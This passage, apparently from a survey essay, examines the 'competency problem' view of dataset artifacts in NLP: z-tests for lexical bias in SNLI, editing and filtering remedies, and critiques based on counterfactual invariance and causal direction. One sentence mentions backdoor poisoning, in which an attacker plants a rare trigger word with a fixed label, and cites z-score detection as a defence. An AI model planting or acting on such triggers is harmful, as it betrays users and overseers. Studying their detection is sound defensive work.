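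Gardner and colleagues do not think that people really compose examples this way. They offer the model as a first approximation to what many known biases do to a dataset. Its main consequence is that more data from the same writers will not help. The observed share p̂ among n occurrences is an average of n yes/no outcomes, so it has mean 1/(2 − r) and the usual binomial variance, p(1 − p)/n, which here equals

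(1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n).

As n grows, the variance shrinks and p̂ settles on 1/(2 − r), not on 0.5. (The paper prints this variance with the whole fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)² squared, apparently by mistake. At r = 0 that would give 1/(16n), when the variance for a fair coin is 1/(4n). The error does not affect the test that follows, which uses the standard formula.)

### The z-test

A share of 52.6% could also be luck. The paper's test measures how far the observed share is from the even share p_0, in units of the variation that chance alone would produce:

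z = (p̂ − p_0) / √(p_0(1 − p_0)/n).

With two labels, p_0 is 1/2, and a word exceeds a chosen threshold z when its share is above 1/2 + z/(2√n). The more common the word, the smaller the required imbalance.

The threshold has to allow for the number of words tested. SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, and at the 1% significance level about 280 would look biased by chance even if none were. Gardner and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of tests. For 28,000 words, this puts the threshold just under z = 5.

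For the writer with r = 0.1, the expected share is 0.526 and the expected score is about 0.053 × √n. That is 0.5 after 100 occurrences of the word and 1.7 after 1,000, both too low to be convincing. It reaches 5 after about 9,000 occurrences. Since chance moves the score up or down by about one, a word with this bias has roughly an even chance of passing at that point, and needs about 16,000 occurrences to pass 95% of the time.

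This helps explain the paper's claim that realistic datasets deviate more and more from competency problems as they grow. The imbalance for the word stays at 52.6% as the dataset grows, but the evidence for it gets stronger. In the paper's test on a random 24% of SNLI, far fewer words passed than in the full set, as one would expect even if the writers' habits were the same in both.

### What the test found in SNLI

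Earlier studies, including that of Gururangan and colleagues, had looked for artifacts with pointwise mutual information, which compares the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label with the label's overall share. Because SNLI's labels are balanced, this ranks words by the first share alone. A word that occurs once has a share of 100% and goes to the top of the list, so researchers set a minimum count by hand. The z-score takes the count into account. A word that occurs 20 times, always with "contradiction", scores 6.3. A word that occurs 40,000 times and is "neutral" in 40% of cases instead of the expected 33.3% scores 28.

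With this test, Gardner and colleagues found many more artifacts in SNLI than the older method would suggest, including familiar ones such as "nobody", "sleeping", "cat" and "outdoors". The most extreme is "nobody". Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, count 2,368 training pairs with the word that are labeled "contradiction" and 13 that are not, for a z-score of about 68. But the two highest scores for "neutral" belong to "for" and "to", and the highest for "entailment" belongs to "there", words that would not stand out by their label shares alone.

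A later recount in *No More Distractions* (2024) roughly matches the original plot, with differences that may come from how the two teams split text into words and set their thresholds. The recount left out stop words, which are very common words that text-processing programs often discard. Serrano and colleagues also left them out when picking SNLI's most biased words, because stop words get high scores just from appearing so often. Both follow-ups therefore dropped the kind of word that the z-test had added to the list. There was reason to drop them, because any imbalance becomes statistically significant with enough occurrences. At 125,000 occurrences, a share of 34% instead of 33.3% is enough to pass the test. A high z-score is thus good evidence that an imbalance exists but little evidence that it matters.

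To test whether models learn these imbalances, Gardner and colleagues used two language models from 2019, ALBERT trained on SNLI and RoBERTa trained on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset. They gave each model a single word as the premise with an empty hypothesis, then the same word as the hypothesis with an empty premise. They averaged the probabilities the model assigned to each label across the two inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores to the 50 with the lowest.

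| Dataset | Label | Difference in the model's average probability for the label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | entailment | +14.7 points |
| SNLI | neutral | +7.9 points |
| SNLI | contradiction | +12.5 points |
| RTE | entailment | +2.2 points |

The paper attributes the small effect on RTE to the dataset's size, about a hundredth of SNLI's. That may be right, but the two rows also come from different models. The paper uses one-word inputs because automatically swapping words inside real sentences would have produced mostly nonsense, but it warns that such inputs are very unnatural and may not fully reflect how a model treats the same word in a sentence. The experiment is decent evidence that the models had learned the imbalances, but weaker evidence that the imbalances decide answers on full inputs, where a model has much more information to use. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises come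 closer to testing that.

### Editing the data

A common remedy for artifacts is to make small changes to existing examples and relabel the results. Gardner and colleagues ask when such local edits remove an imbalance. Among edited texts that contain a given word, e is the probability that the editor inserted the word rather than left it in place, and s, the edit sensitivity, is the probability that the edit changed the label.

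Before the edit, a fraction 1 − e of these texts already had the word, and label 1 had a share of 1/(2 − r) among them. The remaining fraction e did not have the word, and their labels were evenly split. Together the share of label 1 was

q = (1 − e)/(2 − r) + e/2.

The edit then reverses the label with probability s, so the new share is q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s. Subtracting 1/2 and simplifying gives

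new imbalance = (1 − 2s) × (1 − e) × old imbalance,

where the imbalance is the distance of the share from 1/2. The product is zero in only three cases: there was no bias to begin with (r = 0), the editor inserted the word in every edited text that has it (e = 1), or the edits changed the label exactly half the time (s = 1/2). This is the paper's Proposition 1 in its corrected form. The version in the conference proceedings states a different condition, which the team replaced after a colleague found an error in the proof.

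Inserting every word into every text that lacks it is impractical, so the advice is to aim for s = 1/2, where half of the edits change the label. If none of the edits change the label, the imbalance stays the same, and if all of them do, it reverses.

The derivation assumes that the features, the edits and the label changes are all independent. Human editors constantly break this assumption. Someone who turns praise into criticism by replacing "amazing" with "terrible" produces texts in which the new word always comes with the new label, which creates one artifact while removing another. The team concedes that no human edits to language can realistically meet the assumption, and treats the result as a guideline that editors should change the label about half the time, whichever words they edit, and keep checking the data.

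They compared this guideline with existing edits of two datasets, BoolQ, which pairs paragraphs with yes/no questions, and IMDb, which consists of film reviews. For BoolQ, the features were the words of the question. Many words had a significant imbalance in the original BoolQ questions, but almost none did in the edited ones. In IMDb, imbalances were as widespread in the edited reviews as in the originals. Edit sensitivity is consistent with this difference. Its median over the words in BoolQ was 0.43, close to the recommended 0.5, and at that value the formula leaves about a seventh of the original imbalance. In IMDb it was 1.00 for every word, because every edit had changed the label.

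Two datasets are limited evidence, and the sensitivity varied a lot from word to word in BoolQ. The IMDb result also depends on looking at the edited reviews alone. If an edit reverses a review's label but keeps a word, that word appears in one review with each label, so a training set with both versions would be balanced for every word the editors left in place.

Edited examples can also help counteract a learner's bias toward simple rules. The sensitivity of a rule at an input is the number of single features whose reversal would change the rule's answer. In the table of four verdicts, changing the adjective reverses the label, and so does adding or removing "not", so the correct rule has a sensitivity of 2 at every input. A rule that follows only the adjective has a sensitivity of 1. A dataset sampled at random from a huge space of inputs almost never includes two that differ in just one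 feature, and a low-sensitivity rule can often fit all the labels. As Gardner and colleagues point out, many measures of complexity are correlated with sensitivity, so a learner biased toward simple rules will tend to choose the low-sensitivity rule even when the task requires the other. Edited examples supply the missing pairs that differ in one feature. On this account, Occam's razor is part of the problem in language tasks, although it was the best available answer to grue.

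### Filtering and more annotators

Another remedy is to discard part of the data. Gardner and colleagues tested a subset of SNLI that Swayamdipta and colleagues had selected in 2020 with a method called Dataset Cartography. The subset contains examples that the method classifies as "ambiguous" because a model's confidence in the correct label fluctuates during training. "Ambiguous" here has a different meaning from the one used earlier for datasets. Previous work had found that models trained on this subset generalize better than models trained on all of SNLI.

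After balancing the labels, Gardner and colleagues compared the filtered subset with a random sample of SNLI of the same size. The filtered subset had far fewer significant words, both among common words with mild imbalances and among the notorious ones, and the difference can't be due to having less data. They take this as support for the competency assumption. The result is suggestive, but examples that keep a model unsure differ from the rest in many ways, so the better generalization may not come from the balanced words. Gardner and colleagues also caution that removing a whole example because of one word is wasteful, and that filtering could entirely remove a word like "nobody", which nearly always comes with the same label, from the dataset.

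Hiring more annotators helps if their habits differ, since one person's reluctance to write "amazing" in a negative review is then offset by other people's habits. It doesn't remove the effect of habits they share. All the SNLI workers read the same instructions, for example, and if the sentence about animals outdoors suggested certain words to them, ten times as many workers would have used the same words.

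### How later datasets have used the test

Researchers have used the test for longer than they have defended the claim behind it. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) turned the test into z-filtering, a procedure for building datasets. A language model generates sentence pairs, and a program filters them in batches. Before each batch, the program computes z-scores on the pairs accepted so far and lists the highest-scoring features for each label. It then rejects any new pair that contains a feature listed for that pair's label.

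The procedure rejected about 85% of the output from a generator trained on SNLI in the ordinary way, so the researchers retrained the generator to avoid the offending features. The language model BERT, trained on filtered original pairs and filtered new ones, scored 82.8% on the hard part of the SNLI test set, up from 80.3% with the original training data. Its score on the full test set fell from 90.5% to 88.1%. Some loss is expected there, because a model can still use the artifacts to score well on the full set. But when the researchers kept all the original pairs and only added filtered ones, BERT scored 81.8% on the hard part and 90.7% on the full set, so part of the gain came without any loss on the full set.

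In *JAMP*, Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka (2023) ran the test while generating their data, a Japanese inference dataset about time expressions. When a word correlated with a label, they changed the vocabulary or the sentence templates. Nearly every word in the finished training set was below the threshold, whereas a substantial number were above it in an earlier English dataset on the same subject. This is probably the easiest setting for the method, since a program fills in the templates and annotators' habits can't affect the data. The test is also used in security, where an attacker trying to control a model can plant a rare word in the training data, always with the same label. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) uses z-scores to detect such words.

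In *FinNLI*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) used z-filtering on 21,304 sentence pairs about company finances, with hypotheses written by GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Their list of features included single words and word pairs, hypothesis length, overlap between hypothesis and premise, and the number and density of financial terms. They found that a longer list of forbidden features and smaller batches lowered the z-scores further but removed more data.

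Other recent audits look for the same kind of pattern with different statistics. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) examines inference data written by language models and counts a word as a giveaway if at least 80% of its occurrences have the same label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) ranks word pairs in SNLI by a score based on mutual information. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) measures how well several surface features together predict the label. It uses the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of another, so guessing scores 0.5. SNLI scores at least 0.578 and MultiNLI, its successor with more varied texts, 0.641. HaluEval QA, which tests whether a model can recognize made-up answers, scores 0.973, partly because the made-up answers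 differ in length from the true ones.

*UNMASK* (2026) is closer to the original test. It looks for patterns in chatbot responses marked "chosen" or "rejected", using significance tests with a correction for testing many patterns at once. Among mathematics problems, the odds of being chosen are 22.7 times as high for responses with the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step". In another part of the data, the names of the houses in *Harry Potter* are associated with being chosen. The *Harry Potter* correlation is surely an accident of which questions were in the set. The step-by-step correlation is harder to judge. The phrase proves nothing about the mathematics that follows, but it is a sign that the response sets out its steps, which may be part of what makes an answer good. A significance test does not distinguish between the two correlations. Under the competency assumption both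 would be artifacts, so treating them differently requires some other justification.

### Which features are simple?

The claim cannot apply to every feature. "The premise entails the hypothesis" is also a feature of a sentence pair, and it should correlate with the label "entailment". So the claim must be limited to simple features, and Gardner and colleagues say in a footnote that what counts as simple is "somewhat arbitrary". They consider it uncontroversial to count single words as simple, and they leave open that a dataset builder might also want to control for more complex features.

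Words are a reasonable choice of single feature, since they are roughly what speakers combine to make sentences, but the same meaning can take one word or two. A critic could call a film "uninteresting" or "not interesting" and be making the same complaint. Under the competency condition, the combination of "not" and "interesting" may predict a negative label, but "uninteresting" must appear equally often in positive and negative reviews.

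The difficulty has the same form as Goodman's. In the table of four verdicts, we described each review by its adjective and by whether it contains "not". We could instead describe it by its adjective and a new feature, "agreeable", which a review has if it is "amazing" or "not terrible". This description contains the same information, because the adjective and "agreeable" together determine whether "not" is present. No single feature in the first description carries any information about the label, but "agreeable" determines the label by itself. Whether a task is a competency problem therefore depends on which features we take as basic, just as whether "green" is disjunctive depends on which color words we take as basic.

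Later work has extended the original claim to more complex features as needed. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) calls that claim the "every-word" definition of a spurious correlation and argues that the definition should also cover some combinations of words. Wu and colleagues require a list of features to be uncorrelated with the label, including the predictions of a neural network that has read the whole hypothesis, which are not a simple feature. They chose these features because they consider them irrelevant to the task, whereas the original claim chose features for their simplicity. They describe the features as "task-independent" and invite others to add any feature that should not be correlated with the labels.

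There is also a practical reason to worry about drawing the line at single features. Serrano and colleagues weighted the SNLI training pairs to bring the label shares of 3,866 words closer to even. The average deviation from even fell from 0.057 to 0.040 for those words, but rose from 0.059 to 0.122 for a random selection of 200 word pairs. This suggests that a dataset can come closer to the competency condition for words while moving away from it for the next simplest features. Models trained on the reweighted data were still significantly more accurate on test pairs whose label was the usual one for the words in them. One explanation they offer is that the models recovered the single-word correlations through the word pairs. They doubt that anyone can remove the imbalances at every level of complexity at once, and conclude that changing the data may not be enough.

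The paper contains an exception to its own rule. Besides SNLI, Gardner and colleagues tested data on whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb or to the noun before it. In "We ate spaghetti with forks" the phrase belongs to "ate", and in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" it belongs to "spaghetti". The features were pairs of a verb and a preposition, such as (make, in), and many were strongly correlated with one of the two answers. Gardner and colleagues note in a footnote that some of the strong correlations are not artifacts. With (have, of), for instance, the answer is nearly always the noun, because a phrase with "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic expressions.

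This is sensible, since in "have a piece of cake" the phrase "of cake" obviously belongs to "piece", but it means accepting that a correlation between one feature and the label can be legitimate. Calling a verb and a preposition a combination rather than a simple feature doesn't avoid the problem, because then the other pairs in the same plot would not be artifacts either, and the paper treats many of them as artifacts. The pair (have, of) is almost perfectly correlated with "noun", and "nobody" with "contradiction", so the statistics do not separate the two cases. The paper treats the first correlation as legitimate because English grammar explains it, and the second as an artifact of the habits of the people who wrote the data. That requires a judgment about where a correlation comes from and what the task is about, which the general rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

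### An assumption about the task

Gardner and colleagues present their condition as an assumption rather than an empirical finding, and no dataset could refute it. If 90% of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive, someone who accepts the assumption concludes that the dataset is biased. The z-test shows how confident we can be that the imbalance is real, but the judgment that it should not be there comes from the assumption. Which features the task intends is therefore decided by a view of what it takes to understand language, not by the labels.

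The assumption that every single-feature correlation is an artifact has a respectable basis in the compositionality of language, and it has practical advantages. It is explicit, and anyone can check a dataset against it without first writing down what each word ought to contribute. For natural language inference it is hard to dispute, since a single word such as "cat" gives no information about how two sentences are related. Serrano and colleagues applied it only to inference and to recognizing duplicate questions, where they thought it relatively uncontroversial. Sentiment is a harder case, and *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) examines whether compositional language implies that individual words are uninformative.

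Someone must also decide which tasks the assumption covers. If a team wants a Spanish detector, the single feature "is in Spanish" should correlate perfectly with the label. Gardner and colleagues would presumably say that detecting a language does not require understanding it, but the people who set a task must again decide whether it tests understanding.

Even where the assumption holds, it excludes some rules but does not select one. Take the four verdicts again, in equal numbers, and suppose that every review with "amazing" comes from a newspaper and every review with "terrible" from a blog. Half of the reviews from each source are positive, so the source, like each of the words, carries no information about the label on its own, and the dataset satisfies the competency condition. Two rules still fit every label. One combines the adjective with "not", and the other ignores the adjective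 and combines the source with "not". The two rules predict opposite labels for a blog review that calls a film amazing.

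## The objection that only knowledge of the task can separate artifacts from evidence

Under the competency assumption, a correlation between "amazing" and praise has the same status as a correlation between "pizza" and praise. Eisenstein calls this part of the proposal "especially provocative". Suppose reviewers who like pizza wrote the dataset, so both words in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive label. Other reviewers might easily dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any who would use "amazing" as an insult. Also, replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentence as praise, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" turns it into a complaint.

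Editing a sentence in this way is an intervention, which sets one feature to a chosen value and leaves everything else unchanged. Comparing reviews that happen to mention pizza with reviews that happen to mention sushi is not an intervention, because the two groups may differ in many other respects. The correct label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature would never change the label. The term comes from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), which defines it for a model's output. Eisenstein applies it to the correct label and argues that a feature can meet either this condition or the competency condition without meeting the other.

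### A toy grammar for reviews

The argument uses a small random grammar. Every review in it has a subject (pizza or sushi), a copula, which is a linking expression such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective. The copula and the adjective together determine whether the review is positive. Half of the reviews are positive, half are about pizza, and three numbers control the rest:

- α, between −1 and 1, links the dish to the sentiment. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4.
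- β₊ is the share of positive reviews that give their praise directly, as in "was delicious". The others negate a criticism, as in "wasn't disappointing".
- β₋ is the share of negative reviews that criticize directly, as in "was disappointing". The others negate praise, as in "wasn't delicious".

Because the two classes are the same size, it is easy to work out how well each part predicts the label alone:

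p(positive | "pizza") = (1 + α) / 2

p(positive | "was") = β₊ / (β₊ + β₋)

p(positive | "delicious") = β₊ / (β₊ + 1 − β₋)

With α = 0.8, 90% of pizza reviews are positive, so the dish is highly informative about the label. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a review's label. A feature can therefore carry information about the label even though changing the feature does not affect the label, which is one half of the mismatch.

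The other half involves the copula and the adjective. The table shows how 200 reviews divide under three settings.

| | β₊ = β₋ = 0.9 | β₊ = 0.9, β₋ = 0.1 | β₊ = β₋ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "was delicious" (positive) | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| "wasn't disappointing" (positive) | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| "was disappointing" (negative) | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| "wasn't delicious" (negative) | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| Share positive among reviews with "was" | 50% | 90% | 50% |
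| Share positive among reviews with "delicious" | 90% | 50% | 50% |

With both betas at 0.9, most people say directly what they think. The copula doesn't predict the label, and a positive adjective is 90% predictive. With β₋ at 0.1, the critics are polite and write "wasn't delicious" where others would write "was disappointing". Now the copula is 90% predictive and the adjective isn't predictive at all. But in every column, replacing "was" with "wasn't" or swapping the adjective reverses the label. A feature can therefore be uninformative on its own even though changing it always changes the answer.

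The copula is uninformative only when β₊ = β₋, and the adjective only when β₊ = 1 − β₋. Both equations hold only when the betas are 1/2, as in the last column. The dish is uninformative only when α = 0. Only one setting of the three numbers therefore makes every feature uninformative, and people would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious" to meet it. A larger grammar has more kinds of phrase whose frequency can differ between praise and criticism, and each adds another condition, so Eisenstein expects fully balanced language to be "vanishingly rare".

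Eisenstein adds that nobody in the first column is biased in any reasonable sense, and that Gardner and colleagues therefore attribute imbalances too narrowly to annotators. This is a little unfair, since they also mention word frequencies in the source texts, but the criticism does apply to the word "artifact", which suggests that something went wrong when people made the data.

### Which correlations will last?

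This distinction matters in practice because some correlations disappear in new text. Eisenstein argues that frequencies change easily from one source of text to another, while the meanings of words are fairly stable. A site whose users prefer sushi would reverse the sign of α, and a rule that relies on "pizza" would then do badly, whereas a rule that relies on "delicious" would fail in this way only if the word's meaning changed.

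That contrast overstates how reliable the adjective is, because the betas are frequencies too. The rule "positive if the adjective is positive" labels 180 of the 200 reviews correctly in the first column of the table, but only 100 among the polite critics, which is no better than guessing. Only the rule that combines copula and adjective is right in all three columns. Relying on one feature alone can therefore be unsafe even where changing it changes the label, and Eisenstein grants that this is a good motivation for the competency condition.

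Authors disagree about whether to call such unstable correlations spurious. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, note that "boring" might be a stronger sign of a negative review for a book than for a kitchen appliance. They do not count this correlation as spurious, because the word directly affects the label. For them, a correlation is spurious when some other factor, such as the hospital a medical record comes from, is linked to both the text and the label, and its link to the label may not hold elsewhere.

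The two criteria differ most when the data are ambiguous. Suppose α = 1 and both betas are 1, so that every review is either "the pizza was delicious" or "the sushi was disappointing". The dish and the adjective each predict every label, like "Spielberg" and "masterpiece" in the earlier table of eight reviews. The competency condition counts both correlations as artifacts, so it gives no reason to prefer either feature. The intervention criterion selects the adjective, which a preference for simplicity could not reliably do. But applying the criterion requires the correct label for "the sushi was delicious", and the dataset contains no such review.

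### Irrelevant features and necessary features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) also argue against treating all correlations alike in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* They compare two features that researchers have called spurious. A good model should ignore the director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", because the review is still clearly positive without it. But if a premise says that a sum grows over time and the hypothesis says that it "will not grow", the model has to use the word "not", because without it we can't tell that the hypothesis contradicts the premise.

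They make the distinction exact with two probabilities from the literature on causation. For a feature x and a label y:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would stop being y if we replaced x with something else, among examples that have x and y.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the label would become y if we put x in, among examples that have neither x nor y.

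Necessity and sufficiency both depend on context. The word "not" doesn't affect the label of the hypothesis "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" if the premise says that she was happy, and the name *Titanic* matters in a review that says a film is on a similar level to *Titanic*. Joshi and colleagues therefore average each measure over contexts. Irrelevant features score low on both measures, while negation scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency.

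To estimate necessity for inference data, they had a language model replace the feature in a random sample of 20 examples, then judged the new labels themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for punctuation. The sample is small, but the gap between punctuation and the other two is hard to attribute to chance.

Their measure of spuriousness is one minus the probability of sufficiency. They admit that, taken strictly, this measure may make every feature in language spurious, which resembles the claim of Gardner and colleagues. The measure also gives an odd result in Eisenstein's grammar. Adding "wasn't" to any positive review that lacks it makes the review negative, so "wasn't" has a sufficiency of 1 for the negative label and a spuriousness of 0. Yet the word does not determine the label, since "wasn't disappointing" is praise.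 Sufficiency is measured only on examples that do not yet have the label, so a word that always reverses the label counts as sufficient. In longer texts, adding "not" often leaves the label unchanged, so "necessary but not sufficient" describes the word better.

The distinction does predict how models respond to the usual remedies. Joshi and colleagues compared word overlap with a pair of exclamation marks they had planted in MultiNLI (MNLI). For each feature, they balanced the labels, trained RoBERTa-large only on examples with the feature or only on examples without it, and tested it on both kinds. Accuracy varied a lot between the groups for overlap but barely at all for the exclamation marks. Models trained on pairs with high overlap did poorly on entailed pairs with low overlap, although overlap had never predicted the label in their training data.

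They suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. A reader needs to know only that "whole" and "entire" are synonyms to see that cold weather for "the whole week" implies cold weather for "the entire week", but needs geography to infer that someone living in northern Canada lives in a cold place. Balancing the labels removes a correlation but doesn't supply the knowledge that the rarer cases require.

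Another remedy is to erase a feature from the model's internal representation of the text. Erasing the exclamation marks did not significantly affect accuracy on the inference task. Erasing overlap sharply reduced accuracy on the pairs for which overlap gives the wrong answer, even though the procedure was supposed to help with those pairs. One would expect this drop if the model needs overlap in combination with other features.

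Even measuring reliance is harder for a necessary feature. Replacing a director's name and checking that the prediction stays the same is a fair test, but replacing "not" should change the prediction. Researchers instead use examples that share the feature but have different labels, and these examples can be hard for other reasons. RoBERTa-large correctly classified 56.2% of the pairs without entailment in HANS, a test set of sentence pairs with complete word overlap, compared with 93.6% of the high-overlap pairs without entailment in MNLI. The low HANS score may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar, since HANS includes sentences such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", whose constructions are rare in MNLI.

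Joshi and colleagues also criticize the competency proposal for treating any reliance on a single feature as undesirable. This seems to misread the proposal. In a balanced set of verdicts, the correct rule still uses "not" every time. The competency condition prevents a model from succeeding with "not" alone, which Joshi and colleagues also want to prevent.

### What is held fixed?

The intervention criterion is hard to apply in general, because knowing which changes to a text leave the correct label the same would require a causal model of the language. Eisenstein doubts that anyone can build one that handles every fluent sentence. The alternative is a partial model, which states a few things that should not affect the label. For example, the sentiment of a film review should not depend on who the actors are, even though the two may be correlated.

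Veitch and colleagues call it a "herculean task" to list every hidden property of a text, such as topic, tone and quality of writing, and to say how each affects the label. They instead choose one factor that should not matter and divide the text into a part the factor doesn't influence, a part that doesn't influence the label, and the remainder. They never have to specify which words belong to which part. The drawback is that nobody can use ordinary data to check whether a model is invariant to the factor, because a dataset contains only one version of each text.

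People can write the missing versions, but it is often unclear what they should write. Feder and colleagues ask how anyone could turn a book review into a restaurant review and leave everything else the same. Their other example is converting American English into British English. "Colors" must become "colours", but "congress" should become "parliament" only if we think the writer's country influences the subject matter as well as the spelling. They also warn that annotators who rewrite sentences to remove negation may replace one shortcut with another.

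Even the toy grammar is a simplification, because in real reviews the label can depend on the subject. "The pizza was cold" is a complaint, but "the beer was cold" is not. Eisenstein says only that changing the subject will usually not change the label, and deciding when that holds takes knowledge of food and drink as well as of English.

More fundamentally, the criterion presupposes the task. Eisenstein's grammar has a second label, which records the dish under review. When α = 1, every positive review is about pizza and every negative one is about sushi. If we write both labels as 1 and 0, the data for "is this review positive?" and "is this review about pizza?" are identical. Yet the correct answer to the first question changes with the adjective, and the correct answer to the second changes with the dish. Anyone running the test must therefore already know which question the labels answer.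 Eisenstein accepts a similar conclusion, that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge. Veitch and colleagues likewise say that whether a model may use a film's genre to predict sentiment is a "problem-specific judgement".

### The direction of causation

It is also unclear whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Eisenstein's grammar generates the text first and derives the label from it, as an annotator would. But a reviewer may have decided on a rating before writing the review. Eisenstein calls the choice of causal direction "somewhat vexed" and leaves the other direction for future work.

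In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021), the cause is typically whichever comes first, the text or the label. By this standard, a review's sentiment causes its text, the opposite of what Eisenstein assumes. Veitch and colleagues also treat star ratings as causes of a review's text, but they treat helpfulness votes as effects of it. Both directions can occur in one dataset. The SNLI workers wrote each caption to fit an assigned label, but for a tenth of the pairs, four extra labels came from people who had read the finished text.

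The causal direction matters because it changes the test a model should pass. Suppose a model should be invariant to the dish. Veitch and colleagues prove that if the label causes the text, the model's predictions for pizza and sushi reviews must have the same distribution within each true label. If the text causes the label, and the link between dish and label comes from a common cause, the predictions must have the same distribution overall. They note that these requirements are generally incompatible. With α = 0.8, the correct rule outputs "positive" for 90% of pizza reviews and 10% of sushi reviews, so it satisfies the first requirement and violates the second.

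Yet in the toy grammar the text causes the label, which seems to call for the second. The mismatch arises because the theorem assumes that the part of the text the dish does not influence is also statistically independent of the dish, which is false in the grammar whenever α is not 0. Veitch and colleagues call this assumption a limitation and say that when it fails, their method discards more information than it should.

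Choosing the wrong requirement can do harm. In an experiment with clothing reviews, researchers altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an irrelevant signal, then trained models with a penalty for violating one requirement or the other. When they reversed the signal, the best model with the matching penalty changed its answer in 1.4% of cases, and the best model with the mismatched penalty did so in 2.8%. On another task, with unaltered product reviews, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the changes it was supposed to ignore.

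*Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu and Jin, 2023) describes three possible histories for a sentiment label. The reviewer may rate first and then justify the rating, or write first and then weigh up the points, or an annotator may infer the reviewer's rating from the text. Existing datasets do not record which of these happened, so we cannot look up the causal direction between text and label afterwards.

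Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to infer from reviews whether the text or the rating came first. They scored the sentiment of each sentence and compared the overall rating with two averages. If the rating was closer to the average of all the sentences, they inferred that the text came first. If it was closer to the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one, they inferred that the rating came first, because psychologists have found that quick judgments give extra weight to the most extreme and final moments of an experience. By this method, the text came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews. This is weak evidence about what reviewers did, because the method puts every review into one group or the other, however small the difference, and even a rule that detected nothing could produce a roughly even split.

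### Do causal features transfer better?

If we prefer causal features because they keep working on new data, we can test whether they do. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 tasks that use tables of data about people. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking as causes, and high blood pressure as an effect. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models restricted to causes, both on the original population and on a new one. Adding effects of the outcome to the causes also improved accuracy on new populations.

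In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that the tasks did not meet the conditions of the theory. Several features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causes of income, such as place of birth, changed their relation to income between populations, while many non-causal features kept theirs. In an artificial example, Machlanski and colleagues reversed the effect of the non-causal features in the test data, and the model that used only the cause did better. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from theory that causal knowledge, even if incomplete, helps most when the new population differs greatly from the old.

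None of these studies is about text, but they weaken the link between a feature being causal and being safe to use. A doctor who diagnoses an illness from its symptoms relies on effects, and nobody would call the symptoms artifacts. If sentiment causes the words of a review, then "delicious" is an effect of the label too. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a feature's link to the label will hold where people use the model, and the feature's causal role is only a partial guide to that.

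### Negation and the adjective

Eisenstein also raises a problem that neither criterion solves. Most people would say that "delicious" expresses sentiment, while "wasn't" only reverses whatever follows it. A model that associates "wasn't" with complaints would seem to have learned the wrong thing, even in a dataset where the association holds. Interest in artifacts grew partly from the discovery that negation words predict the label "contradiction" in natural language inference data.

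But the two parts play the same role in the grammar. Changing either reverses the label, and a dataset builder can make the copula uninformative by setting β₊ = β₋ or the adjective uninformative by setting β₊ = 1 − β₋. Eisenstein says that singling out the copula "requires additional justification", and suggests that this might come from looking at several tasks at once and preferring features that bear directly on only a few of them. This would give the intuitive answer, since negation matters to nearly every task and "delicious" to very few, but it is not a worked-out theory. The necessity measure does not distinguish the two parts, since it is 1 for both in this grammar.

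In practice, researchers still single out negation, but they treat it differently. Veitch and colleagues, working with MNLI, held that the use of negation words should not affect predictions, while Joshi and colleagues classify negation in the same dataset as necessary for prediction.

### Competency as a standard for tests

A defender of competency problems can accept most of this, because the condition is a standard for tests of understanding, not a description of ordinary reviews. Natural text rarely combines α = 0 with both betas = 1/2, but this is no objection to a test, because its designer can choose the sentences. Gardner and colleagues suggest ways to get closer to balance, such as prompting writers with images instead of text, or giving them random words to include. A designer can also check the balance of chosen features by counting, without a causal model or a view about whether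 the text or the label came first.

This reply narrows the original claim. A correlation can be unwelcome in a test without being an artifact in the collected data, and the builder of a working review classifier cannot use the reply to decide which correlations to distrust. The reweighting experiment by Serrano and colleagues also showed that balance gets harder to achieve as the designer tries to control more features. In that situation, Eisenstein advises concentrating on features that are informative even though changing them would not change the label. In the toy grammar, this means balancing the dishes and leaving the betas alone. Gardner and colleagues could object that with both betas at 0.9, a program that reads only the adjective would still score 90%.

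## The objection that default associations are part of understanding language

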